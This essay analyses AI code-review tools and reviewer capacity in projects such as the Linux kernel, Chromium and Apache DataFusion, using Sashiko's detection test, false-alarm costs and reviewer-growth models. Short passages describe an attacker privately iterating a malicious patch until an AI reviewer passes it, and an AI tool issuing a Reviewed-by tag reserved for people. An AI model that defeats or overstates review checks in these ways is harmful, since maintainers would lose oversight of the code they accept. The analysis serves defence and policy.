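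This matters because hard changes take up much of the total time. Suppose the library's 80 weekly changes consist of 60 easy ones that take 30 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 90 minutes each, for 30 hours per group. A tool cuts the time spent on easy reviews by 60% and doesn't help with the hard ones. The average saving per change is 45%, but the total time falls by only 30%, from 60 hours to 42. A reviewer who thinks of a typical change could honestly report a bigger saving than the project gets.

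A reviewer who reads a summary instead of the code will finish sooner but may miss more. The time saved may not go into more reviews, either. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programmes, told Information Age that saving time can lead maintainers to "create a lot more work" for themselves.

The mapping library could check the savings by randomly assigning changes to be reviewed with or without the tool, recording how long each review takes, and adding known faults to see how many the reviewers catch. Until somebody does this, it's safer to treat 40% as what users believe than as a measured gain in review capacity.

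### What Sashiko's test measured

The kernel's developers have at least measured how many faults one AI tool, Sashiko, finds. Sashiko monitors the kernel's mailing lists and reviews the patches sent there. It gives a large language model (LLM) written instructions, some general and some for particular subsystems, and reviews each patch in several stages. These cover design, security, the handling of memory and other resources, and problems that arise when several pieces of code run at once.

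Sashiko's developers tested it on bugs fixed by the last 1,000 commits in the main kernel that carried a Fixes tag, a line naming the earlier commit that introduced the bug. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. The developers suggest that this is in some sense above the human level, since human reviewers had missed all of them.

But human reviewers were bound to score zero, because the test included only bugs that had got past them. Suppose the patches sent to the kernel contain 1,000 bugs, and reviewers catch 800. The tool would find about 107 of the other 200. If it also found 90% of the 800, it would find about 827 in total and beat the reviewers. If it found only 30% of them, its total would be about 347, far fewer than the reviewers caught. The test didn't measure how many of the bugs that reviewers catch the tool would also find.

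The result is much better evidence that the tool is useful in addition to human review. Even if its developers' figure is somewhat generous, a tool that catches a third of the bugs reviewers miss would be well worth running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*, Torvalds has gone further and said that the kernel's automated reviewer outperforms humans, pointing to basic programming mistakes it caught.

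AI tools can also help a reviewer with code she doesn't understand. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* recounts how Torvalds used them in October 2026 on a reported bug in code he found too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. However, Torvalds was unusually well qualified, and he said it had taken him about six months to set up his tool so that it stopped giving bad answers.

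### The cost of false alarms

The detection rate doesn't show how often Sashiko reports a bug that isn't there. In May 2026, Kozlowski complained about its many false positives and misleading comments. In the conference abstract *Citation Needed*, Tabba (2026) writes that Sashiko finds real bugs, but on difficult subsystems it sometimes confidently reports a bug based on a hardware detail that doesn't exist. Tabba argues that such a report does more harm than a missed bug, because it is plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it.

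Suppose 10 of 100 patches contain a serious fault, and the tool flags five of them but also wrongly flags 20 sound ones. If a maintainer can check each report in 15 minutes, all 25 take just over six hours, a small addition to the 75 hours it takes to review the patches. If each false alarm takes two hours to disprove, checking the reports takes about 41 hours. The tool's value therefore depends as much on how easily people can check its reports as on how many are wrong.

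False alarms are also hard to count, because a review comment can be useful even if it doesn't lead to an edit. A good question can help a developer confirm that the code is right or find a problem that needs a separate patch. In the March 2026 discussion *Introduce Sashiko*, developers called for better tests, especially for false positives, and for a vetted set of commits that everyone agrees are correct. They could then count how many of those commits the tool flags.

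Comparing several models can reduce false alarms. Jakub Kicinski reported in August 2026 that developers were running multiple leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). If two models each independently raise a false alarm on 20% of sound patches, both will do so on only 4%. But requiring both to agree also misses real bugs. If each model finds 53.6% of the bugs, again independently, they would agree on only about 29%.

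Another way is to require evidence for the tool's findings. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* tells AI tools that look for bugs to try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, unless the bug is trivial. They should also write a fix and list what they couldn't test. The maintainer can then run the reproducer instead of checking the reported bug by reading through the code. This works best for crashes and wrong results, since a reproducer can't show that a feature will be hard to maintain.

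### When the human stops looking

A tool that finds half the bugs reviewers miss helps only if people keep looking for the rest. Lamb says maintainers increasingly approve changes seemingly because a coding agent has approved them, and that this is harming code quality. He doesn't count these approvals or the faults they let through, and he can't see how closely a colleague read the code.

How much an AI tool helps depends on how carefully the reviewer still reads. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of serious faults and the tool misses 46%. If she still reads every change in full, and her mistakes are independent of the tool's, about 9% of serious faults will get past both. If she approves whatever the tool passes, she will miss 46%, more than twice as many as without the tool.

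If she misses 43% of the faults that the tool leaves, the two together catch as many faults as she used to catch alone. So she can become considerably less careful before using the tool makes the review worse. That calculation is optimistic, though, because people may also find it hard to see the faults that a tool overlooks.

A project could protect a reviewer's attention by having her write her own comments before she sees the AI tool's, as candidates do in Chromium's shadow reviews. She would get less help reading the code, but the project would learn what she catches alone. It could reserve this for code where faults do serious harm and show the tool's comments first elsewhere.

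### Faults that no single change contains

Lamb often sees AI-generated code that does what its author intended but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem no user has, or hides a symptom without fixing the cause. He adds that people make all three mistakes too.

In one case, several contributors sent DataFusion patches for subqueries, which are database queries nested inside other queries. Each patch added a special case to make some new query work, but also introduced several bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began designing a general solution.

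A tool could have caught some of the wrong results and, given all the patches together, might have detected the pattern. But the maintainers also had to decide to leave some users' queries broken for a while so they could build something better. A tool can compare a change with a project's written plan, but the maintainers had not made one yet. It could have suggested a general design, but they would still have had to decide whether it was worth the work.

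### Who may sign and approve

All three projects leave responsibility with people. Under the kernel's rules, AI agents must not add a Signed-off-by line. The person who submits the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, add her own sign-off and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself.

The kernel reserved the Reviewed-by tag for people after Sashiko sent one for a patch in which it had found nothing wrong. Kozlowski objected that a bot can't make the statement the tag stands for. Sashiko's developers had wanted to save maintainers a visit to its website. The tool can still report in ordinary words that it found no problems, without recording a human judgement in the kernel's history.

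Chromium requires two people to take part in a change, even if AI wrote it. Apache's committees elect named people, who must sign a licence agreement, so a tool can't become a committer under the current procedure. Individual Apache projects can add their own rules on AI, as DataFusion does. Lamb says an agent's approval is useful but doesn't necessarily mean the project should merge the code.

Many projects have no rules on AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, about a third had a formal policy that allowed AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. The policies mostly asked contributors to disclose their use of AI and review their own work. About one in five contributors said they never mention using AI.

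### The short life of Assisted-by

The Linux kernel project tried to make disclosure of AI use routine with a tag called Assisted-by. An earlier copy of the kernel documentation shows that the tag originally named the AI agent and the model version. Some developers objected that this gave AI companies free advertising. Corbet circulated Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them (Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*).

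The shorter form was in the documentation by September. On 8 October 2026, attendees at the kernel's Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the tag, and it no longer appears in a copy of the documentation from 5 November.

The tag failed mainly because few people used it. LinuxStans, citing LWN, reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle (about 10%) carried it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. If 90% of patches had AI help and only 10% carried the tag, then 80 of every 90 untagged patches (89%) also had AI help. A reviewer would therefore learn almost nothing from a missing tag.

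Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, had argued for better compliance instead. Koolstra (2026), in *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes him as wanting a "signal" so that he could review LLM-assisted work with that in mind. If he suspected undisclosed use, he could ask, and anyone who lied would be responsible for the lie. Laurent Pinchart likewise thought that a rule can set expectations even if some people break it. He feared that contributors would now resist when a maintainer asked about AI.

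Torvalds replied that the kernel shouldn't make rules about which tools people use. "I expect people to understand what they are doing," he wrote. This is a better standard than disclosure for deciding whether to accept a patch, since people can understand AI-written code and misunderstand code they wrote themselves. But a maintainer can't tell from a patch whether its author understands it, and with disclosure he would at least know when to ask. When a colleague half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag, Arnd Bergmann saw another use for the information, saying it would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

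Although the tag was dropped, the summit suggested that authors still describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in a copy from June 2026, already asked them to say which tools they had used, on which parts, and how they had tested the result. It lets each maintainer decide whether to treat such patches normally, examine them more closely, review them later than other work or reject them.

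### Could a tool become a trusted reviewer?

Suppose Lena, our kernel maintainer, trusts Mei because she has seen Mei find bugs in 20 patches. If a tool has found more bugs in the same driver, Lena seems to have just as good a reason to trust the tool. She can also test the tool better than she can test Mei, by running it on hundreds of old patches with known faults, which would take Mei months to review. The tool checks every patch equally thoroughly, and Lena won't lose it to a job change, as she might lose Mei. A maintainer who refuses to rely on a tool with a better record than Mei's may be letting more bugs reach users.

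The kernel's review process already allows this, because each maintainer decides whose comments to rely on. Once the tool has proved reliable at finding certain memory errors, Lena could stop checking the driver for them. The tool would then do part of a trusted reviewer's job without any rank.

But a measured record applies only to the model and instructions that were tested, so Lena would have to repeat the test whenever either changed. Sashiko's test also used bugs that people had presumably introduced by accident, whereas an attacker like Jia Tan could run the same open-source tool at home and keep editing a malicious patch until it passed. He could also try to learn Mei's habits, but he couldn't privately test each draft on her.

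The record also doesn't show that the tool is accountable. When a bug report arrives eight months later, developers can ask Mei about the patch she reviewed. They could also run the tool again, and it might well find the cause, but unlike Mei, it has no reputation to lose and no duty to fix the problem.

A person can accept responsibility for the tool's decisions, as an employer does for an employee's. Chromium does something similar with its Rubber Stamper bot, which works because the project can state exactly what the bot has to check. But if Lena let an AI tool approve any change to the driver, she would be responsible for decisions she had never reviewed. She couldn't explain them to users, and after a year or two she might not know the code well enough to fix it.

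The strongest technical objection to AI review is that the AI reviewing a change may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it. If both are wrong about how a piece of hardware works, the reviewing AI will judge the faulty code correct. Suppose an AI-written set of changes contains 100 faults, half of them from shared errors. A tool that normally finds 53.6% of faults would find none of those 50 and about 27 of the others, so it would miss about 73.

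The true overlap could be much larger or smaller. Sashiko's published figure doesn't separate faults in AI-written changes from faults in human-written ones. Running models from different companies should help, but they may have learned from much of the same code and documentation. To measure the overlap, researchers could collect AI-written changes with known faults and compare how many faults the model that wrote the changes finds with how many other models and people find.

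For his first AI-assisted kernel patches, Torvalds directed an AI assistant that produced the code, the test programs and the review. He could judge the result from decades of experience, and he ran his own speed tests. A newcomer who works the same way may have no independent check until her patch reaches a maintainer.

A project can therefore reasonably let a tool review every change first, and let it approve changes alone where software can verify that they are safe. For every other change, someone still has to decide whether the project wants it and take responsibility for it, which limits how much reviewer time the tool can save. Suppose the mapping library's reviewers spend 45 minutes on each change, 20 of them looking for faults. If a tool halves that 20 minutes, a review takes 35 minutes and the ten reviewers can handle 103 changes a week. If the tool finds every fault and raises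 no false alarms, each review still takes 25 minutes, and they can handle 144 changes a week, 1.8 times as many as without the tool.

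## Whether the reviewer pool can grow as fast as AI output

A tool that lets the mapping library's reviewers handle 1.8 times as many changes gives them that gain once. If the number of changes keeps growing every year, the library will need more reviewers every year too. The argument that it can't get them fast enough has four steps:

1. Existing reviewers have to train new ones.
2. Training takes months, and many people leave during it or afterwards.
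3. Neither limit applies to AI systems, which can write more changes as soon as somebody pays for more computing.
4. So the number of changes per reviewer rises.

The fourth step follows from the other three only if the number of changes grows by a larger percentage each year than the number of reviewers. Reviewers can train new reviewers, so their number can also grow by a percentage every year. If it keeps up with the number of changes, the load on each reviewer doesn't rise.

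### A growth rate for reviewers

The yearly growth rate of a project's reviewers, g, is the number of people each reviewer trains in a year minus the share of reviewers who leave:

**g = sH ÷ m − a**

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Hours each reviewer gives to the project in a year | 300 |
| s | Share of those hours that goes on training | 0.2 |
| m | Training hours for each successful promotion | 120 |
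| a | Share of reviewers who leave in a year | 0.15 |

These values are assumptions, though 300 hours matches the six hours a week used for the mapping library. Its ten reviewers would spend 600 hours a year on training, which is enough for five promotions. An average of 1.5 reviewers would leave each year, so the pool would grow by 35% in a year, from 10 to 13.5. At that rate, it would double in about 2.3 years.

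Suppose the number of changes doubles every year. The reviewers start with 64 changes a week, the most they can review at 45 minutes per change after setting aside time for training.

| Years from now | Changes a week | Reviewers | Changes per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 128 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 256 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 512 | 24.6 | 20.8 |

After three years, the library has more than twice as many reviewers as at the start, but each faces about 3.3 times as many changes. Together they can properly review only 157 of the 512 changes.

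A tool that cuts review time by 40% would multiply capacity by 1.67. Since the load per reviewer grows by 48% a year in this example, the tool offsets about 1.3 years of growth. By then, reviewers are as overloaded as they were before the tool, and the load keeps rising.

The 120 hours per promotion include time spent on people who never become reviewers. Suppose reviewers spend one hour on each of 50 newcomers and another 70 hours on the one they promote. Promoting one newcomer in 50 is consistent with the rate of about 2% that Tan and colleagues found in popular projects. If AI tools triple the number of newcomers but no more of them become reviewers, each promotion takes 70 + 150 = 220 hours. Annual growth in the number of reviewers falls from 35% to 12%, so the number takes about six years to double. After three years, the load would be 5.7 times its starting level.

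The example probably overstates how fast the reviewer pool can grow. It assumes one promotion a year for every two reviewers, whereas Apache gained about one committer for every 31 it already had in its 2026 fiscal year. Many Apache committers are inactive, but even if only half were active, Apache would have gained about one for every 15 active committers.

### What the promotion delay adds

The formula assumes that people trained in one year become reviewers by the start of the next. But an outsider may need two years to become a trusted reviewer. In that case, this year's new reviewers began training the year before last, when there were fewer reviewers to train them.

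Suppose the library had eight reviewers last year and has ten now. By next year, 8.5 of the ten remain and last year's eight have produced four new reviewers, for a total of 12.5. The pool therefore grows by 25% instead of 35%, even though each promotion takes the same number of hours. If candidates need three years, it grows by about 20%.

The delay matters most when a project tries to match very fast growth. To double its reviewers every year, the library would have to spend 46% of their hours on training if candidates need one year, and 92% if they need two, which would leave little time for review. The share doubles because, in the two-year case, only half as many reviewers are available to train the candidates as will be in place when the candidates are ready, so each has to train twice as many people.

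Even a smaller increase in training would reduce review time before adding to it. If the library raised the share of time spent on training from 20% to 40%, and candidates needed two years, it would have 25% fewer hours for review during the first two years. It would roughly catch up in the third year and have about 15% more hours in the fourth, provided it could find twice as many good candidates. A maintainer with 500 open changes may reasonably doubt that the project can wait that long.

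### Recruiting people who already know how to review

A project can avoid some of the training by recruiting people with experience elsewhere. In *Matching Skills, Past Collaboration, and Limited Competition*, Fang, Herbsleb and Vasilescu (2023) define a project's labour pool as the developers it could plausibly recruit. Across 516,893 Python projects, those with larger labour pools attracted more new contributors, as did those whose potential recruits had the right technical skills or had worked with current members. Competition from similar projects also mattered.

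The study counted code contributors, not people who became reviewers. Still, someone who has reviewed code for a similar library might need far fewer than 70 hours of training. Recruiting such reviewers works well for one popular project but doesn't help all projects at once, because the Sundays a reviewer spends on the mapping library are no longer available to the database library she used to help with.

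The supply of potential recruits is also growing more slowly than the number of changes. GitHub had more than 180 million developers according to its 2025 annual report and more than 225 million a year later, an increase of about 25%. Many of them are beginners. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026), a Japanese article about a GitHub blog post, describes a widening gap between the number of open-source participants and the number of maintainers who feel responsible for a project.

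GitHub recommends that projects set out a clear path from contributor to reviewer to maintainer. Newcomers would then know what to aim for, but documenting the path doesn't by itself give existing reviewers more time to train them.

### How fast reviewers leave

Contributors often leave for reasons that a project can't control. For *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, Miller, Widder and colleagues looked for established contributors who had made at least 100 commits in each of three consecutive half-years and then almost stopped. They wrote to 702 of them and received 151 usable answers. The most common reason, which 37 people gave, was a new job that didn't support open-source work. Another 25 had changed roles or projects, and 24 had lost interest.

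The researchers also compared 103 people who had stopped with 103 who had carried on. Changing jobs and working mostly in office hours both raised the risk of leaving. Paid reviewers can train faster than volunteers, but projects that rely on them may lose them when their jobs change. People who did more work were less likely to leave, which is some evidence against the idea that a heavy workload drives reviewers away. But the most committed people probably also do the most work. The data are also from before AI-written changes became common.

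Core developer turnover may be higher in the projects that receive the most AI-written changes. *Myth* (2024) summarises Ferreira and colleagues' study of 174 projects, in which turnover was high in large projects and those owned by organisations. Projects with higher turnover also tended to fix bugs more slowly.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects (16%) had lost all their core developers at some point. New core developers took over 128 of those, so roughly one project in ten lost its core developers and didn't recover.

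None of these figures is a yearly loss rate for trusted reviewers, so the 15% in the example is a guess, but the load rises at lower and higher rates too. If 30% of reviewers left each year, their number would grow by 20% a year and the load would be 4.6 times as high after three years. If nobody left, the number would grow by 50% a year and the load would still be 2.4 times as high. Keeping reviewers happy can slow the increase, but can't stop it while changes double every year.

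### How fast changes are growing

The problem is recent, judging by GitHub's yearly totals. Developers merged 402 million changes in its 2024 reporting year, 538 million in 2025 (up 34%) and 1.3 billion in 2026 (up 142%), according to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*. A project whose reviewers grew by 35% a year would have kept up with the first increase but not the second.

Growth was still accelerating at the end of that period. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that developers merged nearly four times as many changes in September 2026 as a year earlier. AI agents started 17% of new changes in March and more than 40% in September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*.

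These totals cover all of GitHub, including companies' private code and people's personal experiments. About 55% of commits since June went into new repositories, most of which probably have no established reviewers to overload. Contributions to public repositories rose 2.2-fold in a year, from 1.12 billion to 2.5 billion, but that count also includes new repositories.

GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) gives a narrower measure, the amount of work that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. It rose by 16% in the first quarter of 2026, or about 81% a year if that pace continued. So it is reasonable to assume that changes will double every year for 2026, though individual projects will differ widely. Assuming that they will keep doubling for three years is much riskier, since the surge is only about a year old.

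Cost and computing capacity also limit AI output. GitHub had to add 4 million processor cores in 2026 to handle the extra activity, and in theory a high enough price would slow the growth. But buying computing capacity takes much less time than training a reviewer, and the person who pays for an AI-written change usually isn't the person who has to review it.

### A company that doubled its output

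The clearest evidence of what happens to reviewers comes from a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output by counting merged changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

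The company roughly reached its target in ten months. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI didn't cause all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

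The total number of changes grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people who reviewed them grew to 1.5 times. Judging by these figures, the number of active developers also grew by about half, so the company seems to have gained reviewers about as fast as it gained developers. The load per reviewer still doubled, because each developer was producing twice as much.

Before the increase, people reviewed 89% of changes, and they left a comment on 39%. By the end they reviewed 68% and commented on 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows where the additional changes went:

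| What happened to a change | For every 100 changes before | Out of 310 changes by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. This is what one would expect if each reviewer spread a fixed amount of attention over more changes, though a reviewer can still read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

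Automated reviewers covered much of the rest. The share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company let software approve some changes without a human reviewer.

So far, the company has seen little sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers didn't open more bug fixes than new features after merging AI-written changes. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. Because the number of changes tripled, about five times as many went unmerged, and reviewers may have spent time on those too.

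These measures could miss serious problems. A merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the company has made approval easier, and a badly designed feature may cause trouble for years before anyone removes it. The study didn't measure security holes, outages or how hard the new code will be to maintain.

An open-source project would find it harder to copy what the company did. When a change at the company goes wrong, a manager can ask the employee who wrote it to fix it. The mapping library's maintainers can't ask that of a stranger who has sent changes to 20 projects. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on a typical company's gains.

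Reviewers on older projects may face a smaller increase in work. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Many popular open-source projects began well before 2022. If the same pattern holds there, their regular contributors may produce fewer extra changes than GitHub's totals suggest, although this doesn't limit how many changes strangers send.

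### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that finished software increased much less than code did after developers adopted AI tools. They matched people who had adopted the tools with similar people from a year earlier who hadn't, and compared how their activity changed. The result is what we would expect if the people who handle code after it is written hold up the work.

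Developers who used every kind of AI tool in the study, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and their releases rose by 30%.

The gap between 180% and 30% is a little misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for unsupervised agents, since those agents can't release software. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30%.

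Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If AI multiplies the code that reaches a stage by A while the human work stays the same, the output of that stage grows by this factor:

**G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

Here θ is how strongly output responds to a small increase in code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra code can make up for missing human work. The researchers estimated σ at 0.25, which is low. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, 1% more code at first raises output by 0.5%. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to review, combine and finish it. If AI could also do the human work, this limit would disappear.

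The model fits the argument about reviewers well, but the data don't show that review is the cause. Testing, planning and deciding what to build could also hold up releases. The number of releases is also a crude measure of finished work, since a project that releases monthly will have 12 releases a year even if each contains three times as many changes. And many of these repositories may have only one developer, with nobody else to review the code.

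People may not want all the additional software, either. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces.

### Does every change need a reviewer?

One reply to the argument is that projects don't have to review everything AI can write, and weak demand for the extra software supports that reply. Projects already accept many changes without a recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes by AI agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review activity for 61% of them. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

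Some of these changes had human oversight. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without recording a review, and a developer who directs an agent may check its work before merging it herself. But *On Autopilot?* also found that changes from people with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a more reassuring picture of ordinary AI use. In the 224 organisations it covers, mainly AI developers, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The typical gap between these and AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points. It vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell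 from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

These studies measure how often people skip review, but not how often they can safely do so. A project can skip human review where software can verify a change, as Chromium does, but to keep pace it has to skip a larger share every year. If the mapping library stopped reviewing half of its changes, it would offset less than two years of the growth in the example. To keep the load per reviewer constant, it would have to cut the share of changes that people review by about a third every year, to 31% after three years and 14% after five. Well before then, it would probably run out of changes that are safe to skip.

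Refusing changes works better than merging them unread. The library could review 64 changes a week however many arrive, using submission limits and a list of priorities to choose them. AI-written changes would then never overload its reviewers, and the quality of the code needn't fall. But the reviewers still wouldn't be keeping up with AI output, since the share of changes they review would shrink every year. How much users lose depends on how good the unreviewed changes are, and someone has to spend at least a little time finding that out.

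### Could the tools keep up?

AI review tools may also improve every year, as AI coding tools do. For the load to stay constant in the example, review time would have to fall by about a third each year. A 45-minute review would have to take about 14 minutes after three years and four minutes after six.

This is possible only if the tools do more than find faults, which takes 20 of the mapping library's 45 minutes of review. A tool that found faults perfectly would offset about one and a half years of growth, after which the remaining 25 minutes would limit the pace of review. If the tool also halved those 25 minutes, it would offset a little over three years of growth.

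Some evidence suggests that AI-written changes are getting easier to accept. In February 2026, developers merged 83% of agent-started changes within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other changes, according to @IT. By September, the rate for agent-started changes had risen to 90%, while the rate for others hadn't moved. Better code could explain the rise, but so could less careful reviewing, and the numbers include private projects where people merge their own agents' work.

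Results from the company that He and colleagues studied are less encouraging. After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, though they didn't need more rounds of revision. Some of that time may have been waiting, so the difference doesn't prove that reviewers took longer to read AI-written changes, but human review clearly wasn't getting a third faster each year.

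Future tools might judge a project's needs as well as its maintainers do. A project could then let them approve most changes, and the growth formula would no longer matter for its review capacity. The project would still need people to take responsibility for the results.

### Could AI train reviewers faster?

Faster training would help more than a one-off improvement in the tools, because it would raise the growth rate of the reviewer pool. If AI halved the hours per promotion from 120 to 60, the number of reviewers would grow by 85% a year. If the number of changes doubled every year, the load per reviewer after three years would be 1.3 times its starting level, instead of 3.3 times.

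An AI tutor could explain an unfamiliar codebase at any hour and set practice reviews with known mistakes. Ouf and colleagues found that people who explored a project broadly early on were more likely to become core contributors, and AI tools make this much easier. But their study didn't test AI tools, and in the randomised trial, AI assistance left programmers worse at comprehension and debugging. That result suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the tools, and candidates may learn less if they ask for answers rather than exercises.

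Better tutoring alone wouldn't be enough, because reviewers would still spend hours on newcomers who are never promoted. If the library has 150 newcomers for each promotion and its reviewers spend an hour on each newcomer, the number of reviewers can grow by at most 25% a year, even if training the successful candidate takes no time.

Saving time on first submissions may be easier. Suppose an AI tool checks that a newcomer has followed the rules and supplied a working example, so that a reviewer needs only 15 minutes for each of the original 50 newcomers. A promotion then takes 82.5 hours, and growth rises to 58%. Quick screening will turn away some good people. If it turned away half of them, the library would need 100 newcomers for each promotion, but growth would still be 48%, as long as enough newcomers kept arriving.

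AI can do less to shorten the time a candidate needs to show she is accountable. If the library halves the hours per promotion but candidates still need two years, the number of reviewers grows by 51% a year instead of 85%. The load would then be 2.3 times as high after three years.
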